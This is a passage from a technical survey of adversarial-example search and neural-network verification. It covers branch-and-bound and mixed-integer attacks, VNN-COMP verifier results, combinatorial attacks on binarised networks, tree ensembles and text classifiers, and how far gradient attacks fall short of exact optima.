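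Many ReLUs are still undecided after several rounds, so the attack fixes more of them before passing the most promising cases to a mixed-integer solver. This step is known as diving. If a ReLU is in the same state, on or off, in every near-miss, the attack fixes it in that state, on the assumption that an adversarial example would share it. If a case leaves 300 ReLUs undecided and the near-misses agree on 260 of them, the solver has only 40 on-or-off choices to make. However, if the assumption is wrong for even one ReLU, the solver may miss an adversarial example that the case contains.

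At the same time, the attack searches upwards from the bottom of the tree by large neighbourhood search. It takes one near-miss and fixes every ReLU to its state there, except for those on which the near-misses disagree. The solver looks for the lowest margin over all settings of these free ReLUs. Twenty free ReLUs allow up to about a million patterns. The solver can reach a better pattern even if a gradient attack would have to pass through inputs with a higher margin to get there. Restarting PGD from the near-misses did not help, because earlier attacks had already optimised them.

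If a solution is still not adversarial, the attack can add it to the pool, which can change which ReLUs it fixes or frees next. The method also allows looser rules, such as fixing a ReLU when it has the same state in 90% of the near-misses, but Zhang and colleagues required 100% in their experiments.

### Tests on undecided inputs

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on eight networks, starting with all 10,000 test images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They removed the images that AutoAttack or either of two strong versions of PGD could break. Each version of PGD took 1,000 steps from each of 500 starting points. They then removed the images that α,β-CROWN could certify. This left one undecided image across two networks with certified training, and 3,200 across the other six, which have between about 1,300 and 6,200 ReLUs.

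Both BaB-Attack and the MIP solver, Gurobi, had up to an hour for each undecided image:

| Network | L∞ budget | Undecided images | Broken by MIP solver | Broken by BaB-Attack | MIP solver, average time (s) | BaB-Attack, average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 47 | 20 | 20 | 66 | 36 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 616 | 20 | 32 | 2,210 | 167 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 151 | 3 | 3 | 989 | 55 |
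| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 265 | 1 | 1 | 867 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 914 | 3 | 6 | 1,852 | 108 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 | 938 | 66 |

The average times exclude images on which a method timed out, so the two averages for a network can cover different images. Still, BaB-Attack was more than ten times as fast as the MIP solver on most of the networks. Zhang and colleagues gave the solver tight bounds from the same family of verifiers, so a poor encoding can't explain the difference.

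In total, BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of the 3,200 images, and the MIP solver found them for 56. For more than 97% of the images, BaB-Attack found no adversarial example, and there was still no proof of robustness. For MNIST B, the attack lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy from 73.62% to 73.30%, the largest change for any of the networks, while the verifier's lower bound was 67.46%. For CIFAR-10 F, robust accuracy could still be between 9.00% and 20.81%. The tree search therefore proved that strong gradient attacks had missed some adversarial examples but could not determine how many. Nearly all the remaining images may be robust, or their adversarial examples may be too hard for this search to find.

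Zhang and colleagues also tried six other attacks, including FAB and Square Attack with more steps than usual. Together they broke at most 11 of the 3,200 images. They took less than 12 seconds per image on average, so the methods did not all get the same amount of computation. On images that no attack could break, BaB-Attack usually reached a lower margin than the gradient attacks, so its perturbations were closer to the worst case.

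Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method and repeated the attack on the two MNIST networks to see which parts mattered. The test on network A used 20 images, and the full attack succeeded on all of them.

| Version of BaB-Attack | Broken on MNIST A (of 20) | Broken on MNIST B (of 616) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
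| Guided beam search and large neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
| All parts | 20 | 32 |

The bounds were a useful guide on the smaller network, but on network B most of the success came from searching around near-misses. Without that search, BaB-Attack broke only 6 images, or 10 with diving, while the MIP solver broke 20. The method therefore depends heavily on gradient attacks getting close to an adversarial example first.

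BaB-Attack can take several minutes per image, whereas gradient attacks often take a few seconds. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for images on which faster attacks have failed, and do not intend it for large vision models that current verifiers cannot handle. They have since built the attack into α,β-CROWN.

### Solving one linear region at a time

An attack can also skip the tree and choose complete activation patterns directly. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, use this approach to look for the smallest perturbation. In the linear region around a chosen input, the class scores at a point z are V·z + a for some matrix V and vector a. For the correct class c and a rival class l, the attack solves

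> minimise ‖δ‖, subject to (V_l − V_c)·(x + δ) + a_l − a_c ≥ 0

with x + δ restricted to valid images inside the region. This restriction requires one linear inequality for each hidden ReLU. The problem is a linear program for L1 and L∞ and a convex quadratic program for L2, so a solver can find the best adversarial example in the region exactly, or show that the region contains none. Only the choice of regions is heuristic.

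A search that moves from one region to a neighbouring one may have too many neighbours to check. The best point in a region usually lies where several boundaries meet. If ten boundaries meet there, up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions share that point, and possibly none of them contains a smaller perturbation.

Croce and Hein therefore choose regions at random. Their attack starts from the perturbation that DeepFool finds and also solves the region containing the original image. It then samples points near the best perturbation so far and near others up to 1.5 times as large, and solves the region containing each point. Keeping some larger perturbations helps the search escape a poor part of input space. With their experimental settings, one run checks at most 1,531 regions.

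Croce and Hein's attack samples points by choosing a random direction and then a random distance, so that it also checks regions close to the current perturbation. If it sampled uniformly from a ball, almost all the points would be near the surface, because 99.96% of the volume of a 784-dimensional ball lies in the outermost 1% of its radius.

They compared the method with Carlini and Wagner's attack on 18 fully connected networks with 1,024 to 10,240 ReLUs. For 16 of the networks, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were 1.3% to 9.0% larger on average. The relative sizes varied much more across individual images. Carlini and Wagner's perturbation was five times as large as the one from the random search for one image and 27% as large for another.

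More computation helped with some of the failures. Croce and Hein took 79 images on which their attack had done clearly worse and ran it seven times, starting each new run from the previous result. It found a smaller perturbation than Carlini and Wagner's attack on 24 of them. On two tiny networks, the random search matched the exact optimum for every image tested. It took about two seconds or less per image, while the MIP solver took more than 1,000 seconds.

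*Linear Program Powered Attack* (Seck, Loosli and Canu, 2021) uses the gradient to choose the next region. The attack, LiPPA, first solves a linear program in the region around the original image. From the solution, it takes small gradient steps until it enters a new region, where it solves another linear program. It stops when the perturbation is small enough, when it can't find a new region, or when it runs out of time. Each linear program is the mixed-integer program for the whole network with all the binary variables fixed to match the current activation pattern.

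Searching region by region is more promising if an image has few linear regions nearby. Seck and colleagues sampled 6,144 points within an L∞ distance of 0.05 of each of 100 MNIST images, using networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. In a network with ordinary training, they found about 25 unstable ReLUs per image on average, which could have produced about 24 million patterns, but the samples fell into only 541 regions. With certified training, they found about four unstable ReLUs, and the samples fell into 14 regions.

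These counts may be far too low, since 6,144 points can't reveal more than 6,144 regions and are likely to miss small ones. Seck and colleagues also argue that 20 lines can cut a plane into at most 211 pieces, far fewer than the 2²⁰ patterns that 20 ReLUs would allow. But this limit applies only to networks with two inputs. If a network has at least as many inputs as ReLUs in its first layer, that layer can produce every possible pattern somewhere in input space, though not necessarily within the attacker's budget.

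LiPPA found adversarial examples that earlier attacks had missed, but it also missed some that exist. On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, it raised the proven error rate under attack from 3% to 4.5% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. For another network, exact search had already established an error rate of 3.6%, but LiPPA reached only 3.2%. Successful searches took between 0.25 and 2.5 seconds on average, while failed ones took 16 to 37 seconds. An attacker can therefore stop each search after a few seconds and miss few of the adversarial examples LiPPA would have found.

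A tree search can rule out far more patterns at once than a region-by-region attack. A single positive bound on a case with 100 undecided ReLUs rules out up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, while solving one linear region settles only one. But a negative bound doesn't provide an adversarial example, whereas the program for a single region finds one whenever the region contains any. The local search in BaB-Attack combines the two approaches by starting from a complete pattern, as LiPPA does, but letting the solver consider every combination of states for the free ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues did not compare BaB-Attack with LiPPA or Croce and Hein's random search, so their results don't show which approach works best on hard images.

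### Newer ways to explore the tree

More recent work has tried to find adversarial examples sooner without giving up the possibility of a proof. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, developed ABONN, which gives each open case a score:

> ½ · (depth / number of ReLUs) + ½ · (bound / lowest bound)

Both bounds in the second term are negative, so a more negative bound gives a higher score. The score includes depth because the relaxation becomes tighter as the search fixes more ReLUs, so a negative bound deep in the tree is stronger evidence that an adversarial example exists. ABONN usually follows the branch with the higher score, but it adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited, in case the scores are misleading. If it finds no adversarial example, it can still prove that none exists by working through all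 the cases.

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on networks with 512 to 6,756 ReLUs and allowed 1,000 seconds per problem. On three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, ABONN solved 248 of 336 problems, while a search that visited cases in the order they arose solved 76 and α,β-CROWN solved 110. On two MNIST networks, ABONN solved 149 of 216 problems, the in-order search solved 154, and α,β-CROWN solved 139. ABONN's advantage was clearest on problems that had an adversarial example.

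The comparison probably understates what α,β-CROWN can do. The experiments ran on an eight-core machine, apparently without a GPU, although α,β-CROWN relies on GPUs for much of its speed. The experiments also included no separate comparison with gradient attacks, which might have found many of the same adversarial examples sooner.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reduces the number of bounds a verifier computes along each path. Bounds tend to rise as the search fixes more ReLUs, and the verifier can stop at the first positive one. The method checks at exponentially growing depths until it finds a positive bound, then repeatedly halves the last interval to find where the bound became positive. If this happens after 20 splits, checking after every split takes 20 bounds. Checking after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 splits and then searching between 16 and 32 takes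 about ten.

### What complete verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the best overview of how large a network verifiers can handle. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks across two tracks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

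α,β-CROWN won in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved that 1,982 properties held and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Some problems that used to be very hard are now routine. Three tools solved all 186 problems about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, each within the 116-second limit. Some of these had originally taken days to solve, and attempts on others had never finished. Four tools also solved all 100 problems in which a network encoded a random 3SAT formula with up to 100 variables. 3SAT is NP-complete, but random formulas of that size are evidently manageable.

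On image classifiers, α,β-CROWN had the following results:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

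The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is the largest network in the table, but in some of its problems the attacker can change only one pixel. The vision transformers are more than a thousand times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their problems unsettled, even though the allowed perturbation was only 1/255. The organisers of the residual network benchmarks removed images that a simpler verifier could certify, so those results are not success rates for typical images.

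Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool settled more than 123. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal errors in verifiers, such as false proofs, because they removed the images on which PGD found adversarial examples.

SoundnessBench checks for such errors by including counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. SuperSimple, a tool that uses PGD and bound propagation without splitting, found none. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. α,β-CROWN also received one penalty, which the competition gives for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample.

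Ladner and colleagues also report a larger test of α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks with certified training. They tested 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and the verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 problems (5%) unsettled. Those failures alone used more than 800 hours of computing time. The failure rate was highest, at 14.3%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 2/255. That network classified 85.4% of unperturbed images correctly, and its robust accuracy could be between 60.3% and 74.6%. The verifier left only about 1.3% of the problems unsettled for the two CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, but those networks were about 57% accurate on unperturbed images.

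## Combinatorial search when gradients are missing or uninformative

BaB-Attack relies on gradient attacks to get close to an adversarial example, but attackers don't always have a useful gradient to follow. The scores of a binarised network or an ensemble of decision trees stay constant until the input crosses a threshold and then jump, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. A network behind an online service may have useful gradients, but the attacker sees only its outputs. Words can't change by small amounts, so the gradient at one word poorly predicts the effect of replacing it. In these cases, the attacker can search over a finite set of choices instead.

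### Binarised networks

A binarised network restricts its weights to −1 and +1 and replaces the ReLU with the sign function, which outputs +1 if its input is zero or more and −1 otherwise. The sign function has no useful gradient, so an attacker can replace it with a function that rises in a straight line from −1 to +1. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, found that this substitute can be misleading. When they varied one input of a small network with three hidden layers, the real network's scores changed very differently from the substitute's.

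They therefore wrote the attack as a mixed-integer program. Each unit has one binary variable h, which is 1 if the unit outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs −1. If the unit's weighted sum a lies between L and U, the constraints are

> a ≤ U·h,  a ≥ L·(1 − h)

h must be 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. But the relaxation is very loose. If a unit adds up 100 inputs of ±1, L is −100 and U is 100. When the sum is 2, the true value of h is 1, but the relaxation allows anything from 0.02 to 1.

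The solver became too slow as the network and the perturbation budget grew. With two hidden layers of 100 units and an L∞ budget of 0.01, it found the best perturbation for every MNIST image tested, in 27 seconds on average. With 200 units per layer, the average rose to 777 seconds, and with larger budgets most runs reached the 1,800-second limit.

Khalil and colleagues' faster method, IProp, solves one layer at a time, starting from the output:

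1. Find the ideal outputs for the last hidden layer. A unit matters only if its weight for the target class differs from its weight for the current class. If the weights are +1 and −1, the unit should output +1, and if they are −1 and +1, it should output −1.
2. Set as goals the units that already have their ideal output, plus a few that don't (at first, 5% of the layer's width).
3. Solve a small mixed-integer program to find outputs of the previous layer that meet as many goals as possible. If several solutions are equally good, take the one that changes the fewest units. Repeat this back to the first hidden layer.
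4. Solve one more program to find a perturbation within ε that produces as many of the first layer's desired outputs as possible.
5. Run the network on the perturbed image, keep the perturbation if it improves the target's score relative to the current class, and start again.

Each program covers only one layer, so the solver usually finishes within a few seconds. But the method doesn't apply the limit ε until step 4, so the earlier steps may have chosen outputs that no allowed perturbation can produce. Adding only a few new goals at a time makes this less likely.

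On the smaller networks, IProp found adversarial examples for nearly as many images as the exact solver did. It also did better than a repeated version of FGSM on almost every network and perturbation budget, including a budget of 0.005, little more than one step on a 255-step brightness scale. FGSM improved little after about 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later. Starting IProp from the result of five seconds of FGSM could raise its success rate considerably, so the substitute gradient was still of some use.

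IProp can't prove that an image is robust. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) work in the opposite direction, from the input to the output. For each layer, they solve small integer programs to find constraints that every reachable set of outputs must satisfy, such as a unit that never changes sign. They then add these constraints to the full program. This lets them determine whether an image is robust under larger perturbation budgets than earlier integer-programming methods could handle in the same time, but they still describe the basic formulation as hard to solve because its relaxation is loose.

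### Decision-tree ensembles

At each branching point of a decision tree, the model compares one input feature with a threshold and goes left or right, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees, and the sign of the sum gives the class. Suppose there are two features and two trees:

- Tree A gives +1 if x₁ and x₂ are both at most 5 or both above 5, and −1 otherwise.
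- Tree B gives −2 if x₁ is at most 1, and +0.5 otherwise.

At (0, 0) the sum is −1, so the class is negative. The nearest input with a positive sum is just beyond (1, 0), where the sum is 1.5.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, find the nearest misclassified input with a mixed-integer program that needs no big-M constants. The program has one binary variable for each distinct threshold. In the example, p₁ = 1 means x₁ ≤ 1 and p₂ = 1 means x₁ ≤ 5, so the program requires p₁ ≤ p₂. Each leaf also has a variable between 0 and 1. Further constraints ensure that each tree has exactly one active leaf, consistent with the thresholds on the path to it. The active leaves' values must add up to a total with the wrong sign. The threshold variables place each feature in a known interval, so the solver can compute the distance from the original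 input directly.

The problem is still NP-complete in the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues turn each clause of a 3SAT formula into a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and the negative of the total number of clauses if it is false. The sum of the outputs can be positive only if every clause is true.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their exact method on 100 MNIST images with models that told 2s from 6s. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees had a test error of 0.25%, and a random forest of 80 trees had 0.20%. These were among the most accurate models in the test, but they were also the easiest to fool under every norm. A neural network had the same test error as the boosted trees but required larger perturbations. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the view that linearity makes models vulnerable, because tree ensembles are extremely non-linear.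 However, they attacked the neural network with gradient descent, so its true minimum distortion may be smaller than they measured. The comparison with the linear models is more reliable, because they computed the exact minimum for those too.

Adversarial training can make the exact search much harder. Kantchelian and colleagues trained another boosted ensemble on more than 11 million adversarial examples, each with up to 28 changed pixels. The solver had not finished a single search after a day on six processor cores. The new ensemble resisted changes to a few pixels better than any other model in the test, but it was easier to fool than the original ensemble under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

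### Swapping one leaf at a time

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, describe an input by the leaf it reaches in each tree. All inputs that reach the same leaves form a box, and the point in the box nearest the original input is easy to compute. LT-Attack, their method, starts from a misclassified input and checks every box reachable by changing the leaf of one tree. It moves to the misclassified box nearest the original input and repeats this until none of the misclassified boxes it can reach is nearer than the current one.

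In the two-tree example, suppose the attack starts at (6, 6), where the sum is 1.5. Moving only one feature below 5 makes tree A give −1 and lowers the sum to −0.5, so a search that changes one feature at a time gets no nearer than about (5, 5). The attack can move both features across the threshold together by swapping tree A's leaf for the one where both are at most 5. Tree B's leaf stays the same, so x₁ must remain above 1, and the nearest point in the new box is just beyond (1, 0), which is the exact optimum.

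The choice of neighbouring boxes made a large difference on MNIST. Changing one feature at a time gave an average L2 perturbation of 0.229. Trying every leaf of every tree reduced it to 0.081 but took 2.4 seconds per image. LT-Attack reached 0.108 in 0.1 seconds.

The table compares LT-Attack with the exact solver and with Cube, a random search that sets a few features at a time to the edge of the L∞ budget. Distances are averages in the L∞ norm. The Covtype dataset covers forest cover, and HIGGS covers particle collisions.

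| Boosted trees | Exact distance | Exact time | LT-Attack distance | LT-Attack time (s) | Cube distance | Cube time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.014 | 375 s | 0.029 | 0.24 | 0.056 | 4.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 15 min | 0.028 | 0.37 | 0.038 | 5.5 |
| Covtype | 0.028 | 10 min | 0.032 | 0.04 | 0.036 | 1.0 |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 52 min | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, robust training | 0.270 | 20 min | 0.290 | 0.23 | 0.296 | 4.0 |

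LT-Attack was nearly optimal on Covtype and HIGGS, but its perturbations were about twice as large as necessary on ordinary MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models. This error can distort comparisons between models. According to LT-Attack, robust training made the MNIST model ten times as hard to fool, while the exact distances imply about nineteen times. (The solver was so slow that some of its averages cover fewer images.)

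Exact search remains a useful check on tree ensembles. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, attacked tree ensembles that detect malicious network traffic, changing only features that an intruder could control. With a budget of 0.2, both a random forest and a boosted ensemble still detected about 99.7% of the attacks. A search that tried only the two ends of each feature's allowed range could miss a vulnerable interval between them, so Zaro also tried values on either side of the trees' thresholds. This barely changed the result, and exact mixed-integer search confirmed it. Yet the ensembles, though robust around the attacks they had been trained on, did not generalise well to new ones. When Zaro left a whole family of attacks out of the training data, the random forest detected only 76.2% of that family on average and the boosted ensemble only 40.2%.

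In other cases, a model appears robust because the attack's search failed. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that an attack that estimated gradients hardly lowered the accuracy of boosted trees on phishing data. Nearby inputs usually reach the same leaves, so the estimated gradient was almost zero and the attack moved in an essentially random direction. Square Attack, which does not estimate gradients, showed that the trees were vulnerable.

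*Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) uses mixed-integer programming to train decision trees instead of attacking them. It found that existing training heuristics already came close to the best possible robustness for small trees.

### Choosing which pixels go up

An attacker who can see a network's scores but not its weights can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the loss changes. Doing this separately for each color value of each pixel takes two queries per value, or 6,144 queries for every step on a CIFAR-10 image. Methods such as NES and Bandits use fewer queries by testing random directions, but their estimates are noisy.

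Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, avoid estimating the gradient. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, the best L∞ perturbation changes every input value by the full ε, as FGSM does, so it lies at a corner of the L∞ ball, which is a cube. When Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, most of the changes were at +ε or −ε.

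The attacker then only has to choose which set S of numbers to raise by ε, with the rest lowered by ε. Let F(S) be the resulting loss. The attack first inserts whichever element raises F most, and continues until no insertion helps. It then removes elements in the same way. Finally, it tries the complement of S, which reverses every change, and keeps whichever set gives the higher loss.

To save queries, the attack treats blocks of pixels as single elements. It starts with blocks of 4 × 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 32 × 32 on ImageNet, which gives 192 elements either way, and later splits each block into four. It also avoids remeasuring every gain after each insertion. If gains can only shrink as S grows, an element's old measurement is an upper bound on its current gain. The attack therefore remeasures the element with the highest bound and inserts it if its gain still exceeds every other element's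 bound.

### The one-third guarantee and how local search fails

A set function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding an element to a set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside it. Suppose F is a nonnegative submodular function on the subsets of V, and S is a subset that no single insertion or removal improves. Then at least one of S and its complement V∖S achieves at least a third of the maximum value of F.

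Since no single insertion helps and returns diminish, no group of insertions helps either, and the same is true of removals. So F(S) is at least as large as both F(S∪C) and F(S∩C). Submodularity also implies that

> F(S∪C) + F(V∖S) ≥ F(V) + F(C∖S)

> F(S∩C) + F(C∖S) ≥ F(C) + F(∅)

Adding these, cancelling F(C∖S) and dropping the non-negative terms F(V) and F(∅) gives

> 2F(S) + F(V∖S) ≥ F(C)

If F(S) and F(V∖S) were both less than a third of F(C), the left side would be too small.

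A third of the worst loss may not change the label. If the worst cross-entropy is 3, the network gives the correct class a probability of 5%, but a loss of 1 means a probability of 37%, which may still be the highest of any class. The loss is also not submodular. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with a linear classifier and two pixels, where raising the first pixel adds 0.57 to the loss and then raising the second adds 1.43. Their theorem allows for such violations by weakening the bound. In the experiments, they made only one pass of insertions and removals at each block size to save queries, so the search may have stopped before reaching a local optimum.

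If returns increase sharply, single changes can fail completely. Suppose there are two pixels, and

> F(∅) = 0,  F({1}) = F({2}) = −1,  F({1, 2}) = 3

Raising either pixel alone lowers F, so the search stops at the empty set, where F is 0, and misses the optimum of 3. Raising pixel 2 changes F by −1 if pixel 1 has not been raised but by +4 if it has, so F is not submodular. The final step of Moon and colleagues' attack would find the optimum here, because it also checks the complement of the empty set, which is {1, 2}. But if there is a third pixel that always lowers F by 4 when raised, the complement becomes {1, 2, 3}, with a value of −1, and the attack returns 0 even though {1, 2} still gives 3.

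The local search worked well in practice despite such traps. The next table gives the results for untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network (budget of 8/255, up to 20,000 queries) and an ordinary ImageNet network (budget of 0.05, up to 10,000 queries).

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 average queries | ImageNet success | ImageNet average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
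| NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 80.3% | 1,660 |
| Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 94.9% | 1,030 |
| Local search | 48.0% | 1,261 | 98.5% | 722 |
| PGD with the true gradient, 20 steps | 47.2% | – | 99.9% | – |

The averages understate the difference, because the stronger attacks also succeeded on harder images. On the CIFAR-10 images where NES succeeded, local search took 247 queries on average and Bandits took 520.

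Local search slightly outperformed PGD on CIFAR-10, but PGD took only 20 steps there. With a smaller perturbation budget of 0.01 on ImageNet, PGD still succeeded on 99.5% of images, while local search succeeded on 81.3% within 10,000 queries. An attacker without the gradient can therefore miss many adversarial examples that are easy to find with it.

### Square Attack

Random changes can take even fewer queries. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by adding vertical stripes, one pixel wide, with each colour channel raised or lowered by ε at random. At each step, it picks a random square, resets the change to each colour channel there to +ε or −ε, and keeps the result if the margin falls. The squares cover 5% of the image at first and shrink as the search goes on.

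Squares work well because the first layer of a convolutional network applies small square filters across the image. If the attack can change 36 pixels, a 3 × 3 filter fits entirely inside a 6 × 6 square at 16 positions. It fits inside a 3 × 12 rectangle at only 10, and scattered pixels may not fill the filter at any position. On an ordinary ImageNet network, changing random pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Squares with independent signs took 153, and squares with one sign per colour channel took 73.

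On the kind of ImageNet network that Moon and colleagues had attacked, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images and took 197 queries on average, while their local search failed on 1.5% and took 722. On VGG-16, Square Attack's median was one query, so the initial stripes often fooled the network without any further search.

Because an L2 ball has no corners, the L2 version of Square Attack moves part of the perturbation from one square to another while keeping its total size at the limit. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which masks its gradients under L2, PGD with 100 restarts left a robust accuracy of 36.0% at a budget of 2.5, while one run of Square Attack left 2.4%. SignHunter, which searches only the corners of an L∞ cube inside the L2 ball, left 94.9%. Each pixel in that cube can change by at most 2.5/√784, or about 0.09, so the search can't make the large, concentrated changes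 that L2 allows.

Square Attack can still miss adversarial examples, as it did in the BaB-Attack tests.

### Replacing words

An attacker can target a text classifier by replacing some words with others of similar meaning. With 15 possible replacements per word, there are about 10⁴⁴ ways to change 20 words in a text of 100. Researchers also test language models with discrete search over tokens, the words and word fragments that these models process.

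*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines f(S) as the highest target-class score an attacker can get by changing only the words in positions S. Adding a position never lowers f, because the attacker can leave that word unchanged. The paper proves that finding the set of at most m positions with the highest f is NP-hard in general.

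A greedy attack adds the best position at each step. If f is submodular, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the largest possible increase in the score. Adding all m positions of the best set would close the whole gap between the current score and the optimum. Because returns diminish, at least one of those positions must close at least 1/m of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After m steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original, which is 36% for m = 20.

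Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two types of network under narrow conditions. The first is a convolutional network whose filters cover non-overlapping groups of words. Its output weights can't be negative, and the attacker may use only replacements that raise every filter's response. The second is a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time, with a single hidden unit, positive weights and an activation function that flattens as its input grows, which rules out the ReLU.

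For the convolutional network, these conditions don't seem to be enough if a group contains more than one word. The network keeps each filter's highest response over all groups. Suppose a filter's response is 1 for one group and 0 for another, and two replacements in the second group would each add 1. Either replacement alone leaves the highest response at 1, but both raise it to 2. The second replacement therefore increases the highest response more than the first, as in the two-pixel example.

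The guarantee also doesn't cover the networks that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments. Their recurrent network had 512 hidden units, and their convolutional network used dropout, which randomly switches off some units. They compared three ways of choosing replacements on the convolutional network, with up to 20% of the words changed:

| Dataset | Gradient only | Greedy, one word at a time | Gradient-guided greedy |
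|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The gradient-only method picks replacements using a linear approximation of the score, which is unreliable because even synonyms can be far apart in the network's representation space. The gradient-guided method uses the gradient only to choose the five most sensitive words, then tries combinations of replacements for them on the real network. This lets it find pairs of changes that help only when made together. It took about a fifth to a quarter as long as the ordinary greedy search. Some of its advantage may come from the dropout, though. Lei and colleagues note that dropout noise can hide the effect of a single replacement, while the effect of changing five words is easier to detect.

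The range of allowed changes can matter more than the search method. In one test, Lei and colleagues' attack succeeded on about 5% of Yelp reviews when it could replace 10% of the words. Paraphrasing up to 60% of the sentences before replacing words raised the success rate to almost 60%.

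## How far gradient attacks fall short of the optimum

Researchers can measure an attack's shortfall only when an exact solver finishes on the same input, so most of the evidence comes from small networks. Some studies compare the size of the attack's perturbation with the minimum distortion, and by this measure gradient attacks look nearly optimal. Others count the vulnerable inputs that the attack misses at a fixed perturbation budget, and gradient attacks sometimes miss a large share of them.

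### Exact distances on tiny networks

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) checked Carlini and Wagner's attack against the exact solver Reluplex. The tests used ten MNIST digits and targeted all nine wrong classes for each, giving 90 cases. The network was 97% accurate and had 24 units in each hidden layer, fewer than 100 in total. The paper also tested an adversarially trained version of this network.

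In each case, Reluplex started from the attack's perturbation and tested smaller budgets until the upper and lower bounds on the distance to the target class were within 0.001 of each other. Many searches ran out of time first. The table covers only those that finished:

| Network and norm | Solved cases (of 90) | Average distance, attack | Average distance, exact | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
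| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In L∞, the attack's perturbations were therefore 12% to 13% above the minimum on average, depending on which of the two distances is the denominator. Six solved cases are too few to say much about the ordinary network in L1.

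The attack did much worse in some cases. The exact perturbation was often 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's, so the attack's was 43% to 67% larger than necessary. Bad results tended to come from the same images. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, for example, the exact perturbations were 21% to 47% smaller across the target classes.

Carlini and colleagues traced the worst failures to the start of the search, where the gradient led away from the best perturbation and towards a poorer local minimum. When they first moved the image a small step towards the exact solution, gradient descent found that solution. Random first steps didn't help much.

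The solved cases were not typical, because Reluplex mostly finished when an adversarial example was close by. On the ordinary network in L∞, the adversarial examples found by the attack were at an average distance of 0.042 for the 38 solved cases and 0.063 for all 90, which implies about 0.078 for the 52 unsolved ones.

Croce and Hein made a similar comparison in L2, using the first 50 MNIST test images and two networks, one with 50 hidden units and one with hidden layers of 50 and 15 units. They divided the size of each attack's perturbation by the exact minimum from a mixed-integer program. L-BFGS in the table is the approximate method Szegedy and colleagues used when they first described adversarial examples.

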